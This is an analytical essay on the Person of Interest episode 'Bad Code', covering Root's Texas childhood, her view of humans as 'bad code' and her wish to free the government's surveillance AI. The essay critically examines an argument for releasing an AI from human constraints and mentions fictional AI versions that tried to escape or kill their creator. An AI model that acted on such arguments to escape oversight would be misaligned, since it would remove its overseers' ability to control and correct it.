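# Person of Interest, "Bad Code" (2012): Root's origins and her wish to free the Machine

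## The episode, its characters and the Machine

*Person of Interest* is an American science-fiction crime drama created by Jonathan Nolan. It ran on CBS for five seasons and 103 episodes, from September 2011 to June 2016. "Bad Code", the second episode of the second season, first aired on 4 October 2012. In it, a computer hacker who calls herself Root holds the programmer Harold Finch captive because she wants to reach the Machine, an artificial intelligence he built for the US government. Finch's friends search her past in Texas for a clue to where she has taken him. The title is Root's term for human beings, whose faults she considers built in and permanent because nobody designed them. She thinks far better of the Machine and wants to free it from the people who run it.

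### The Machine and the people around it

Finch built the Machine after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic surveillance agency, feeds it camera footage and electronic communications from all over the world, which it uses to predict premeditated killings. The government wanted a tool against terrorism, so it acts only on predictions that bear on national security, which the characters call "relevant". Other cases are "irrelevant", such as that of a married couple in a later episode who have each hired someone to kill the other. Every night the Machine deletes what it has gathered on these cases.

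Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, disliked this arrangement from the start. A flashback in the first-season episode "No Good Deed" shows the two men the day before they hand over the Machine. According to a recap on the forum MetaFilter, *Person of Interest* (2024), when Finch mentions the lives it has saved, Ingram corrects him, saying that it has saved "relevant" lives and that everyone is relevant to someone. Ingram later died in a bombing that the government arranged to keep the Machine secret. By the time the series opens, Finch has programmed the Machine to notify him secretly of the irrelevant cases and has taken them up himself.

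The Machine gives Finch only a Social Security number, the nine-digit identifier that the US government issues to each resident. Roffman (2015), in *PERSON OF INTEREST*, a short guide for new viewers, mentions that Finch cannot tell whether the person behind the number will be the victim or the perpetrator. This uncertainty drives most episodes. To deliver the number, a synthetic voice on a payphone reads out a string of words that lead to books. The books' Dewey Decimal numbers, the codes by which libraries shelve them, make up the Social Security number. Finch deliberately limited the information the Machine gives him, and this is one of several constraints he built into it.

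Finch (Michael Emerson) is a billionaire who lives under false names, most of them taken from birds. He cannot fight, so he hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former Special Forces soldier and CIA officer whom the agency believes dead, to find the people behind the numbers and intervene. Two New York detectives help them. Joss Carter (Taraji P. Henson), once an army interrogator, hunted Reese before changing sides during the first season. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) was a corrupt officer whom Reese blackmailed into helping and who has since become a loyal friend. Neither detective knows that the Machine exists.

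Denton Weeks (Cotter Smith) commissioned the Machine as a deputy director of the NSA and dealt with Ingram over it while Finch kept out of sight. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Bad Code*, Weeks remarks in the episode that he and his colleagues had long doubted whether "the idiot in the tux", evidently Ingram, could have built it alone. The wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, adds that the Machine had marked Weeks as a threat as far back as the sale. Weeks had also tried to break into the Machine. He says he was testing its security, an explanation that Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2012) dismisses.

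Root (Amy Acker) is a hacker and contract killer. Her real name, which the audience learns only in "Bad Code", is Samantha Groves.

### How Root came to hold Finch

Root and Finch first met as opponents, at a distance, in the first-season episode "Root Cause". A client had paid Root to have a congressman, Michael Delancey, assassinated, and she chose Scott Powell to take the blame. Powell had lost his job and, according to MetaFilter's thread on that episode, also headed *Person of Interest* (2024), had been hiding this from his family for eight months. A temp agency called him to work at an event with the congressman, and evidence was planted on his laptop. The assassination succeeded, but the plan to kill Powell afterwards failed because the Machine had given out his number and Reese got to him in time. Finch then sent the FBI a recording that incriminated Root's client. In response, Root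 killed the client and made the death look like a suicide from guilt, which cleared Powell and left nobody who could name her. Before she disappeared, she exchanged a few instant messages with Finch, telling him that she had enjoyed having a worthy opponent. She called him "Harold", so he knew that she had found out who he was.

In "Firewall", the last episode of the first season, Root used the Machine's own procedure to reach Finch. She posed as a therapist, Dr. Caroline Turing, and anonymously hired HR, a ring of corrupt police officers and officials, to kill Turing. The Machine then gave out Turing's number. Reese took her for a victim, signed on as her patient, and fought off the men who came to kill her. With help from Carter and Finch, he sent her into the tunnels under a hotel and told her that Finch would be waiting at the far end. Alicia Corwin, a former government liaison to Ingram,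 was also there to confront Finch about the Machine. Root shot Corwin dead, introduced herself, and made Finch drive away at gunpoint. The plan depended on Finch being unable to tell from a number whether its owner is a victim or a threat.

"The Contingency", which opened the second season a week before "Bad Code", follows Root and Finch on the road. Root keeps Finch obedient in public by threatening to hurt bystanders. They stop in Maryland at a house belonging to Weeks's mistress. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Root lures Weeks there and overpowers him. She tells Finch that he has mistaken her purpose. She regards the Machine as a "perfect intelligence" and wants to "set it free" rather than control it.

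Reese has lost Finch, the only man who understands how the Machine works. He tells the Machine through a surveillance camera that he will stop working the numbers unless it helps him find Finch. It gives him the number of Hanna Frey, a girl from Bishop, Texas, who vanished in 1991 at age fourteen.

### The house in Maryland and the search in Texas

"Bad Code" cuts between Root's captives and the people looking for them. Root needs Weeks because he knows where the government put the Machine. Finch confirms that nobody can alter the Machine without physical access to its hardware, so Root tortures Weeks for the location, with Finch in the room. Weeks had once approved the same interrogation methods for terrorism suspects. Later she leaves the two men alone in the house, a trap made to look like carelessness, and Finch helps Weeks get loose. Weeks turns on him. Root, who expected this, takes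 back control of the house and shoots Weeks dead.

Accounts differ on whether Weeks talked before he died. In TV Tropes' *Season 2, Episode 2*, which has the fullest plot summary, he dies with nothing to tell Root. According to the wiki, she made progress. It traces the Machine's hardware by rail from the Bronx to Des Moines, Iowa, on to a freight yard in Salt Lake City, and then to an office building near the airport, a route too specific to have no source. On balance, Root seems to have left Maryland knowing more than when she arrived.

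In Texas, Reese and Carter reasonably but wrongly suppose that Hanna Frey ran away and grew up to be Root, since somebody opened a bank account in Hanna's name two years after she vanished. The local sheriff will not share his file unless Carter names her suspect, so Reese dresses as a delivery man and steals it. They question Hanna's father and the town librarian, Barbara Russell (Margo Martindale), and Reese wins a bar fight against a room of locals. They learn that Hanna died in 1991 and that Root was her friend Sam, the other girl in the library that evening. The casting helps to hide this, because the young actress who plays Hanna looks more like Amy Acker than the one who plays Sam. WTKR's *Made of Bad Code* (2012), a recap on a Virginia station's website, is mostly a cheerful admission of having been fooled.

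Reese now knows who Root is and has two leads on where she is. The first is a novel that Root has been mailing to Bishop every year. Reese traces the purchases to accounts in the names of Von Neumann and Dyson, and narrows the search to Maryland. The second comes from Fusco, who has stayed in New York with the Corwin murder case and with Bear, a military-trained dog that Reese acquired in "The Contingency" and that obeys only Dutch commands. Fusco notices that a new colleague at the precinct is not a detective. The man is Hersh, an enforcer for the officials who keep the Machine secret, and he is there to suppress the case. Fusco listens in on his calls, learns that Weeks kept a house in Maryland for his affair, and tells Reese.

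Reese arrives after Root and Finch have gone, but Finch has left him a coded message. Root had cut the telephone line, so Finch couldn't call anyone. While she was busy with Weeks, he keyed a long number into the phone and dropped a cufflink beside it to draw attention to it. The number is in tap code, a cipher that arranges the alphabet in a five-by-five grid, with C and K sharing a square, and writes each letter as its row number followed by its column number. T is in the fourth row and fourth column, so it becomes 44. Finch's number spells TRAINSTN.

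At the train station, Root realizes that Finch has given her away and tries to carry out her threat against the bystanders. Finch, still groggy from a sedative, spoils her aim, and she escapes in the confusion. Reese takes Finch home to New York, where Bear chews up a first edition of Asimov.

Root telephones Reese soon afterwards and thanks him for finding Hanna, sounding sincere. He threatens to kill her if she comes near them again, and she answers that she will be in touch when she is ready. The closing shots show her with her natural blonde hair, photographing Hersh and a group of men in suits as they collect Weeks's body. Doux Reviews took this to mean that she was now tracing everyone else who knew of the Machine. It counted four people left, since three of the original eight were dead and Finch was certain to refuse her.

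The series shows much of its action as the Machine sees it, through surveillance cameras, with a colored box around each person. A yellow box marks someone who knows of the Machine, and Root's had been yellow since "Firewall", when she was posing as a therapist. In "Bad Code" it turns red, which marks a threat.

### Production and reception

Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, wrote the episode with Patrick Harbinson, and Jon Cassar directed it. The crew shot the Texas scenes in Congers, New York. Acker got the part through Nolan's wife, who admired her in the fantasy series *Angel* and, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, thought she could look innocent and slippery at once. The first broadcast drew 14.58 million viewers in the United States, slightly more than the season premiere's 14.28 million.

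Reviewers liked the episode, mostly because of Root. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* gave it an A-minus. Its critic compared Root with Carl Elias, the crime boss who had troubled Reese in the first season, and argued that Elias brings out the hero's weaknesses, whereas Root brings out Finch's virtues, as a "twisted mirror image" of what he might be without them. The review also wrongly places Root and Finch in Texas for the whole hour. Doux Reviews gave the episode four out of four, and its reviewer was glad to have Finch home with Root still at large. The reviewer for the fan site TV for the Rest of Us found the reunion at the station "deeply satisfying" and thought that nearly two episodes was as long as the series could reasonably keep its two leads apart.

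TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Review* (2012) had more reservations. It treated "Bad Code" as the second half of a film that began with the premiere, and it enjoyed the whole, but it found the Texas mystery a little flat and thought Finch had too little to do. It also complained that the episode never explains why Root is the way she is. The complaint is odd because half the episode is about her childhood, but Root's own reaction supports it, since she laughs when Finch seems to suspect a childhood trauma.

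When the series came to Netflix in September 2015, the entertainment site IGN asked Nolan and Plageman for some of their favorite episodes. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, which cites that interview, Nolan named "Bad Code" because it and the rest of Root's introductory storyline helped to show people what the series could do. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* describes how the series looked in 2011 like the lightest sort of science fiction, with a clever device that supplied a new person to rescue each week. Nolan's reason makes sense against that background, because Root was after the device itself.

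## Root's childhood in Texas and what it explains

### The library in April 1991

On the evening of 15 April 1991, Hanna Frey was playing *The Oregon Trail* on an Apple IIe in the public library in Bishop, Texas. In this educational game, the player tries to keep a party of settlers alive as they cross nineteenth-century America. She kept losing, and Doux Reviews quotes the episode's line "Death by dysentery, again." Hanna's friend Samantha Groves, known as Sam and later as Root, was looking for a book. Hanna was fourteen according to the Person of Interest Wiki's entry on her father, *Brian Frey*, and fifteen according to the Houston Press recap. Sam was about twelve, if the wiki's birth date for Root is right.

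Hanna left when the library closed. Sam stayed to finish the game and won easily, scoring 17,650, about twice the actual world record listed on the Person of Interest Wiki. On her way out, she saw Hanna getting into a car she recognized. It belonged to Trent Russell, a well-liked local man who came to the library's book club.

Sam told the librarian, Barbara, what she had seen. Barbara, who was in love with Russell and later married him, frightened the girl into keeping quiet. When Carter and Reese question Barbara twenty-one years later, she recalls her reply: "I told her, she was a nasty attention-seeking brat."

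Sam tried once more, with an anonymous emergency call. She described what had happened and gave the operator the car's license plate number, but not Russell's name. The police could have found the owner from the plate, but according to TV Tropes, they did nothing.

Russell murdered Hanna and buried her under his patio. The town blamed Cody Grayson, a classmate who had a crush on her. Hanna's father and uncle beat him, and he lost the sight in one eye. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Cody Grayson*, almost everyone in Bishop still thinks he is a killer in 2012. When Reese comes to question him, Cody says Reese can't do anything to him that the town hasn't already done.

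### The revenge on Russell

Sam waited two years, then broke into a drug trafficker's bank account and took $100,000. She moved the money into a joint account she had opened in the names of Trent Russell and Hanna Frey, which made Russell look like the thief. She made sure the traffickers found out where their money had gone, and they killed Russell. Doux Reviews gives her age at this first killing as sixteen, but the wiki's birth date would make her about fourteen.

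Sam put Hanna's name on the account to punish Russell, the man who had killed her. As TV Tropes points out, the choice looks careless for someone who wanted to disappear unless one knows that motive. Any name would have worked for the fraud, but only Russell, and perhaps Barbara, could have understood why the other account holder was a missing girl. The name also left a trail, because credit card companies kept sending Hanna offers at her father's house. He gives one to Carter, and she and Reese then find the account.

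Sam's revenge helped no one else in Bishop. Russell was the one person who certainly knew where Hanna's body was, and after his death it lay under the patio for another nineteen years. Hanna's father still didn't know what had happened to her, and the town still suspected Grayson, whom Sam knew to be innocent. Sam could have cleared him with another anonymous call, but that might have led someone to ask who had set Russell up.

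### *Flowers for Algernon*

Every year, on the anniversary of Hanna's disappearance, Barbara receives a copy of *Flowers for Algernon* in the mail. Hanna had checked the novel out of the library before she vanished, so Barbara knows what it refers to. TV for the Rest of Us calls the mailings "psychological torture". This punishment lasts longer than Russell's, and Root may have lived nearby for part of it. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, she stayed in Bishop until her mother died around 2002, although the same entry also says she dropped out of sight after Russell's death.

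Daniel Keyes published *Flowers for Algernon* as a short story in 1959 and expanded it into a novel in 1966. Its narrator, Charlie Gordon, works in a bakery and has an IQ of 68. Two researchers have used surgery to make a mouse called Algernon far more intelligent, and they try the operation on Charlie. His IQ rises to 185, and he begins to understand that his workmates, whom he took for friends, had been making fun of him. Then the mouse declines and dies, and Charlie works out that he will lose his new intelligence too. He does, and at the end he asks for someone to put flowers on Algernon's grave.

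*Flowers for Algernon* makes sense in Bishop even if it foreshadows nothing, because Hanna was reading it when she died. Charlie's discovery about his workmates also suits a girl who had trusted a librarian, as does his last request for a friend whose grave nobody could find. Sean McKenna, reviewing the episode for TV Fanatic the week it aired, wondered whether the book foreshadowed something about the Machine or meant that Root wanted to become even more intelligent. TV Tropes contributors, who had seen the rest of the season, connect it with the finale, in which Root gains extraordinary abilities through the Machine and soon loses them, much as Charlie does in the novel.

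The false names Root used to buy the books each year lead Reese to Maryland. One is Von Neumann, after John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped develop the first computers. Another is Kelly Dyson, which Vonder Haar thinks probably refers to George Dyson, a historian of computing. He is very likely right, since Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral*, a history of von Neumann's computer, came out in 2012, and Root had just spent an episode calling herself Caroline Turing. Her aliases share a private joke about the history of computing.

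### How the episode hides the witness

Reese already has Hanna's number when the episode opens on her walking out of the library. From then on, nearly every clue has two possible explanations. The bank account could mean that Hanna was alive in 1993, or that someone was using her name. The books could come from Hanna, taunting the woman who had kept quiet, or from somebody who missed her. Vonder Haar compares the mailings with *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, Stieg Larsson's thriller about a girl who vanished decades ago and a present that arrives in the mail every year. The missing girl turns out to be alive and sending the presents, so viewers who noticed the similarity had another reason to guess, wrongly, that Hanna was alive.

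The flashbacks advance alongside the investigation, so the audience makes the same mistake as Reese and Carter. But the right answer appears on screen fairly early. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Hanna's missing-persons report lists a "Groves, Samantha", although nobody in the episode says her full first name.

Carter and Reese discover their mistake when they go back to Barbara. Hanna is dead, and her younger friend, Sam, saw the car and called the police. A flashback shows Sam finishing *The Oregon Trail* in less than a minute, the first real sign that she will become a hacker. Hanna's father then gives Carter a photograph of Sam, and Carter recognizes her as Root.

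Because Root is Sam and not Hanna, her contempt for people starts with those around Russell rather than with anything he did to her. Murderers like Russell are rare, but Barbara was an ordinary, respectable woman who chose the man she loved over a frightened child, and the police had a license plate and did nothing with it. Sam twice did what adults tell children to do and was first insulted and then ignored, but she got results when she stole from a drug trafficker. Someone who generalized from this would distrust respectable people at least as much as criminals, as Root does.

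### Whether Bishop made Root

In "Bad Code", Finch is Root's prisoner and suspects that something in her childhood explains her low opinion of humanity. Amused, she asks him, "You think I was damaged? Some childhood trauma?" and calls the idea "so sweet".

The Doux Reviews critic more or less accepts this, writing that Root "was not a victim of some dark childhood trauma". A reader called tricksterson objected in the comments that a man had kidnapped and murdered Root's best and probably only friend, and that the adult she went to for help had turned on her viciously. The episode never confirms Finch's guess, but TV Tropes contributors agree with the reader and think it safe to assume that Finch is right.

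Part of the disagreement is over the word "victim". Russell never touched Sam, but the same reviewer believes that she was truly attached to Hanna, and if so, it is hard to believe that the murder didn't affect her. The rest is easier to resolve if one asks separately whether a bad childhood caused Root's view of people, whether it excuses what she has done since, and whether it gives anyone a reason to accept or reject that view.

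Root's laughter is weak evidence about the cause of her opinion of people, because she would have reason to laugh whether Finch was right or wrong. She wants him to think she reasoned her way to that opinion, and it would lose much of its authority if he could attribute it to an injury. Her behavior is better evidence, and it plainly shows that what happened in Bishop still matters to her. She has mailed a dead girl's library book to Barbara year after year, and when Reese finds the body, Root calls to thank him.

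Still, some of what makes her dangerous may have nothing to do with Hanna. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, computers made more sense to her than people when she was a child, and she found it easy to hurt others. She tells Finch that she wishes she were a sociopath, because it would make what she does easier. People in Bishop treated Cody Grayson far worse than they treated Sam, and he became an angry man in a bar, but he developed no theory of humanity and carried out no contract killings. So the town's cruelty wasn't enough on its own. It probably gave a solitary and very gifted child a reason to think badly of people, and she probably learned from her revenge how much she could do about it from a keyboard. We can't be sure from the episode, because its flashbacks to her childhood go back no further than that evening in the library.

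The case for excusing Root is strongest with Russell. He had murdered her friend, she was a child, and the adults who should have stopped him had refused to listen. As Doux Reviews puts it, "In her defense, he wasn't exactly a good guy." None of this is true of her later victims. A third-season episode reveals that in 2009 she sent a gunman into the office of a firm that was making millions during the stock market crash. She did it for a business executive who was losing money. The gunman killed two people and wounded five, none of whom had any connection with Bishop or had done anything to her.

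Her treatment of Scott Powell, the man she framed for the congressman's assassination, is worse in one respect. Root grew up in a town that had ruined a boy over a murder she knew he didn't commit. She later arranged for much the same thing to happen to Powell, and meant to have him killed as well. As she had at fourteen or sixteen, she planted evidence and let other people act on it. By then she no longer cared whether the man was guilty. TV for the Rest of Us first says the flashbacks show how Root got to where she is, then narrows this to "her reasons for choosing the path she chose". The second description is better because it recognizes that Root still chose her path, whatever her reasons.

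Even if Finch's diagnosis is correct in every detail, Root's view of people could still be true, because many true beliefs have unhappy origins. Finch would still need to answer her. What she saw in 1991 is some evidence for her view, since Barbara protected a murderer and people in Bishop punished the wrong boy for two decades. But Root draws a conclusion about everybody from a few people in one small town.

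Events in Bishop also provide some evidence against Root's idea that people cannot do better. The sheriff helps Carter once she can tell him what happened to Hanna. His men find the body, Hanna's father buries her, and Grayson is finally free of suspicion. It is a poor record that this took twenty-one years and an outsider willing to listen, but it still counts against Root's view. Sam's own conduct is stronger evidence. At about twelve, she told the truth to a hostile adult, called the police when that failed, and stayed loyal to her friend for the rest of her life.

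## "Bad code": Root's view of people and her test of it

In "The Contingency", Root tells Finch that one day she thought about "all the dumb, selfish things people do" and realized that "it's not our fault. No one designed us." She considers people an accident, "just bad code", and the Machine perfect because Finch designed it. The television news site SpoilerTV opens its review of the episode with this speech.

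Programmers call code bad when it is full of mistakes. A faulty program goes wrong in the same way whenever the same conditions arise, and it would be silly to blame the program. Root thinks of human selfishness like this, and since people have no maker, nobody will correct it for them. In "Bad Code" she complains that people haven't corrected themselves either. According to The A.V. Club, she holds up an apple genetically modified never to turn brown and remarks that "we still haven't upgraded human beings." She apparently thinks engineering could improve people, but she doesn't believe they will improve through effort.

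### Everyone, or only some people

Fans and critics interpret "bad code" in two ways. A TV Obsessive essay on the Machine as a character applies Root's term to human beings in general, while the Person of Interest Wiki defines it as a person who is evil and cannot change.

Root's speech in "The Contingency" is about everyone, since she says "we" and "us" throughout. Whom she means in the next episode is less clear. Person of Interest Wiki's *List of Episodes with a Title Drop* quotes her telling Finch about the scene she has prepared for him: "We're here to observe another kind of code. The bad code." She could be contrasting all human beings with the Machine, or Weeks with better people. Later she uses the phrase to condemn Weeks alone.

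Root could mean that everyone is bad code or that only some people are. The first meaning doesn't single out Weeks, since it applies equally to Finch, Hanna and Root herself. The second is a serious charge that Root could use to decide whom to kill.

To show that everyone is bad code, Root would need to look at many kinds of people, including some with good records who are under no particular pressure. She would also need a reason to blame their faults on the lack of a designer. Her metaphor weakens that explanation, because bad code is designed by a programmer. Plenty of things that nobody designed, such as the human heart, also work well for decades.

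To show that a particular person cannot change, Root would have to follow that person for years, through different circumstances, and see whether anything made a difference. A list of the person's worst acts wouldn't be enough. In a fifth-season storyline, the Machine makes the mistake of judging people by such acts. As cathyleaves (2016) describes it on a television blog, the Machine comes back from near destruction without a sense of time or context, calculates that Finch's team have done atrocious things, and concludes that it must not trust them. Finch has to explain that people develop, and that some of his friends were once much worse than they are now.

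### The test on Weeks

In the Maryland house, Root ties Finch to a chair and makes him watch while she tortures Weeks, who tells her nothing. According to Gizmodo's *Who is more evil?*, Finch eventually begs her to stop. She cuts Weeks down and makes him drink sodium pentothal, a sedative reputed to be a truth serum. Then she goes out, leaving a knife on the table.

Weeks persuades Finch to help him, and Finch slides him the knife. When Root comes back, Weeks ambushes her, beats her savagely and takes her gun. She lets him do it because, as TV Tropes points out, she expects the two men to reveal more if they think they have won.

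Weeks asks Finch whether somebody like Root could get into the Machine, and Finch says she would have to reach the hardware. Weeks tells Finch it has been an honor to meet the Machine's creator and, in WTKR's account, promises to let him go in return for his help. He then apologizes, points the gun at Finch and pulls the trigger, but the gun is empty. Root stuns Weeks with a taser and says to Finch, "What did I say, Harold? Bad code."

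When Root questions Weeks again, he admits that the Machine left on a train bound for Salt Lake City, according to her page on the Person of Interest Wiki. He warns her that she has no idea what she is getting into, and she shoots him in the chest.

### How much the test proves

Root deserves some credit as an experimenter. She predicted what Weeks would do and was confident enough in her prediction to take a beating for it. She also emptied the gun beforehand, so she can't have made up her explanation afterwards.

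However, Root chose a man who was easy to predict. Weeks had approved torture and tried to break into the Machine, so someone who thought well of most people but knew his record might easily have predicted the same betrayal. His behavior is therefore very weak evidence for Root's view of humanity over that person's. She would have learned much more from a prisoner with a decent record, such as Carter, though she would have been much less sure of the result.

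The torture makes the result even harder to interpret. Weeks was hurt, drugged and afraid of being killed, so Root can't tell how much of what he did was due to his character and how much to the previous few hours. In the comments at Doux Reviews, a reader called ChrisB asked why she hung him up when she had a truth drug. Another reader, Josie, answered that Root takes pleasure in pain and would consider torture more classic than a serum. Root herself says that she doesn't enjoy killing people, though she doesn't feel bad about it either. A simpler explanation is that she wanted Weeks to suffer what he had approved for others, which makes sense as revenge but undermines her test.

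Reviewers differ on why Weeks fired. TV Fanatic assumes that he wanted the Machine for himself, while the Doux Reviews critic wondered whether he was protecting its secrets from Root or had "a more sinister reason". Weeks's question about the hardware fits either motive. If he was ambitious, he learned from Finch's answer that what mattered was the Machine's location, which he already had, and that he no longer needed its inventor. If he was guarding a secret, he learned that the Machine was safe for now and that the remaining danger was Finch, who understood it and had already been captured once.

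The wiki records Weeks exclaiming, "She cannot get access to the Machine!", which favors the second explanation. But he had Root at his mercy and turned the gun on Finch. If he feared only her, he could have shot her and taken Finch somewhere safe. He more likely wanted to keep the secret from everyone outside the government, like the officials who had Ingram killed. This would be ruthless, and a disgraceful way to repay Finch, but not obviously selfish. Root's speech is about selfishness, so it depends on Weeks having acted for himself, which she never establishes.

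Whatever Weeks's motive, if his treachery is evidence about human beings, so is Finch's help. Finch had his own reasons to give Weeks the knife, since he was a prisoner too and didn't want Weeks to reveal where the Machine was. But he had also pleaded with Root to stop hurting Weeks, and he took a risk to help a man he had cause to distrust.

Root can hardly claim that Finch surprised her, because her trap depended on him untying Weeks. In "The Contingency" she had told him that every system has a flaw and that his is caring about people, and she used this to control him whenever they were in public. So she already knew that at least one person was reliably kind.

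Root might reply that Finch's kindness is bad code too, since it nearly got him shot. But if helping a man and betraying a man who has helped you are both faults, it is hard to imagine anything a person in that house could do that she would accept as evidence against her claim. In that case the test couldn't have supported her claim, because no outcome would have counted against it.

According to TV Tropes, Root made another prediction during the torture, taunting Finch that "his" bad code would soon make him give up the Machine to save himself. "His" could refer to Weeks or Finch, but the prediction looks weak either way. Weeks held out under torture, and if he talked later, it was after he had been drugged, outwitted and stunned. Finch never gave in. When Root told him after the test that she was on his side and would make him a wonderful partner, he answered, "I'd rather die than give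 you the Machine so please kill me now."

### Reese and the hit man

Root also misjudged John Reese. She had covered her tracks carefully before the kidnapping. According to SpoilerTV, she bought a false driver's license from a clerk, Owen Reynolds, with money she had stolen from him, so that anyone who traced the payment would be led back to Reynolds. Reese found Reynolds dead. But Root had not expected Reese to refuse to work until the Machine gave him another lead.

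Reese had an excuse to give up on Finch. Finch had arranged for the Machine to pass his work to Reese if anything happened to him, but had not planned for his own rescue. The Machine then gave Reese the number of Leon Tao, who had stolen eight million dollars from a white supremacist gang. Reese wanted to look for Finch, but he couldn't bring himself to leave a stranger to the gang, and he saved Tao twice while searching for his friend.

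At the train station, Finch tells Root that Reese contradicts her theory. According to TV Tropes, the argument is that she thinks people follow their worst impulses, yet Reese, a supposedly heartless CIA killer, has gone to enormous trouble to get his only friend back. Root says she has "underestimated your knuckle-dragging friend". She means his intelligence, but she had misjudged his loyalty just as badly.

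Whether Reese refutes Root's view depends on what she is claiming. If she means that all people always act selfishly, he is a clear counterexample. If she means only that everyone has serious faults, he fits her view, since he has killed many people and was prepared to let strangers die when he threatened to stop working the numbers. He is most useful as evidence against the idea that some people can't change. TV for the Rest of Us observes that Root judges him by his past, whereas Finch saw what he might do with the same skills. If she considered only his record as an assassin, she would have as good a reason to call him bad code as she had with Weeks.

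Finch forgets this two episodes later. In "Triggerman", he and Reese try to protect Riley Cavanaugh, a mob hit man who wants to leave the business with a widow named Annie. Finch wants to save only Annie. Doux Reviews quotes him as saying of Riley, "He's a killer. He's just bad code." Reese, who has been a killer himself, insists that they help both.

When Reese brings up the remark at the end, Finch takes it back. According to Gizmodo's *Is Finch starting to lose it on Person of Interest?*, he says that the term applies to computers and that "People can evolve and change." The reviewer objects that the Machine is changing too, and that Finch knows it. This is a fair criticism of Finch's contrast between people and computers, but it doesn't support Root's view, because if even a program can change, calling people bad code doesn't show that they can't change.

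Riley had killed Annie's husband and was looking after her without telling her what he had done. In his review on Mark Watches, Mark Oshiro argues that redemption takes the rest of a person's life, and that Riley had only started to seek it and couldn't get far while he kept that secret from her. Riley gives up his own chance of rescue so that Reese can save Annie. He dies before he can show what he might have become, but his sacrifice doesn't fit Finch's description of him.

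### Whether Root is bad code too

Root includes herself when she says "We're just bad code", and several reviewers thought the description fitted her. TV Fanatic responded to her low opinion of people with "it takes one to know one." TV for the Rest of Us points out that she condemns the government for torture and then tortures Weeks, and it calls her own code "well and truly bad".

Finch tells Root that she is worse than Weeks, "worse than all of them". Gizmodo's reviewer didn't see why, since Weeks was also responsible for deaths and Alicia Corwin, whom Root had murdered, was deeply involved in an illegal surveillance program. The reviewer suspected that Finch called Root worse because she reminded him of himself. A better reason for his judgment is that Weeks tried to kill a man he may have considered a danger to his country, while Root threatened to shoot travelers who had never heard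 of the Machine, only to keep Finch quiet.

None of this makes Root wrong about people, since she can recognize a flaw in others that she shares. But if she accepts that she is bad code too, she has no better claim than Weeks to decide who should live, and she has to distrust her own judgment as much as anyone else's. She shows no sign of accepting either conclusion.

Her conduct is also hard to reconcile with "it's not our fault". She makes Weeks suffer by his own methods, and she has spent two decades reminding Barbara Russell of the girl she failed. Punishing them makes sense only if they could have behaved better, so Root treats people who have wronged someone as though they had a choice, even though she may think of humanity in general as faulty software.

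Root doesn't treat Hanna as bad code either. The A.V. Club's critic saw the yearly books as both justice and remembrance, though cruel to Barbara, and thought Root badly wanted Finch's approval because she had been so lonely since losing Hanna. If Root believed that nobody was worth much, she would have little reason to mourn Hanna for twenty-one years or to want a partner.

Root herself later becomes evidence that people can change. In the third season, the Machine sends her to protect a survivor of the office shooting that Root arranged in 2009. Oshiro, reviewing that episode on Mark Watches, concludes that the Machine is pushing Root to be more human.

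## Should the Machine be set free? Root's argument and Finch's reply

Root makes her case for the Machine in "The Contingency", right after calling people bad code. She tells Finch that what he built is different: "it's perfect. Rational, beautiful – by design." Finch answers that it is "just a machine; a system, that's all." According to SpoilerTV, she replies that anything able to understand human behavior must be at least as intelligent as a human being, so he has created "an intelligence, a life". She says he then "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and gave it to "the most laughably corrupt people imaginable".

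Written out in steps, her argument is:

1. The Machine is rational and perfect, because somebody designed it.
2. Predicting people takes at least human intelligence, so the Machine is a mind and a life.
3. Finch silenced and caged it, and he gave it to corrupt people.
4. So somebody should set it free.

Root mixes three different reasons for freeing the Machine here. If the Machine is perfect, it is safe to release. If it is alive, confining it may be cruel, whether or not it is safe to release. And if its owners are corrupt, it is dangerous in their hands even if it is neither perfect nor alive.

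### What Root is asking for

Root says in both "The Contingency" and "Bad Code" that she doesn't want to control the Machine. In the first episode she wants to set it free, while in the second, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, she wants access to it. These requests differ because someone could have access to the Machine without freeing it. A reader at Doux Reviews wondered whether Root meant that the Machine would be free for someone like her to use or free to act on its own.

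In practice, Root can't free the Machine without controlling it first. Changing it requires access to the hardware, and anyone who can delete Finch's rules there can also write new ones. For a while, only Root's restraint would keep her from doing so, and Finch has just watched her torture a man. This helps to explain why he ignores her distinction between freeing the Machine and owning it. In "Bad Code", she tells him she doesn't want to own it, and he still says he would rather die than "give" it to her.

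### Whether the Machine is perfect

If people are bad code, so is Finch, and Root needs to explain how he designed something perfect. A faulty designer might do that through luck or long correction, but the fact that Finch designed the Machine is no evidence that it is perfect.

The fourth-season episode "Prophets" shows how Finch arrived at a Machine he could trust. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, he made 43 versions. One learned to care about people, and the others tried to escape, to kill him or to kill other versions. Finch designed all 43, so design alone can't explain why the last one was good. He also had to reject the other 42.

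Root also seems to assume that something so intelligent must have good aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a few months before the episode aired. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

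Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that the Machine is dangerous. He also says that if designers succeed in giving a system a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. But the thesis means that Root can't infer the Machine's goals from its skill. Someone planning murders could use a system that predicts them just as well as someone trying to prevent them.

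Root might reply that she called the Machine rational, not just intelligent. Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would understand what is right and feel moved to do it. Bostrom leaves room for this view, but points out that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. When Root makes her speech, she knows mostly that the Machine's predictions are good, which is evidence that it can plan but very little evidence that it can grasp moral facts or be moved by them.

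### Finch's constraints

Root's complaint about the voice and the cage is fair as a description. The Machine gives a number without explanation. For the government, it inserts the number into an FBI or NSA report with no sign of where it came from. Finch designed it this way so that nobody could use it to browse through other people's lives. Users get only the identity of someone to look into, and human beings still have to investigate and decide what to do.

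Finch also made sure that nobody could reach the Machine remotely, since a hacker could use such a connection to take control of it. The Machine repairs and updates itself, so its owners don't need to log in.

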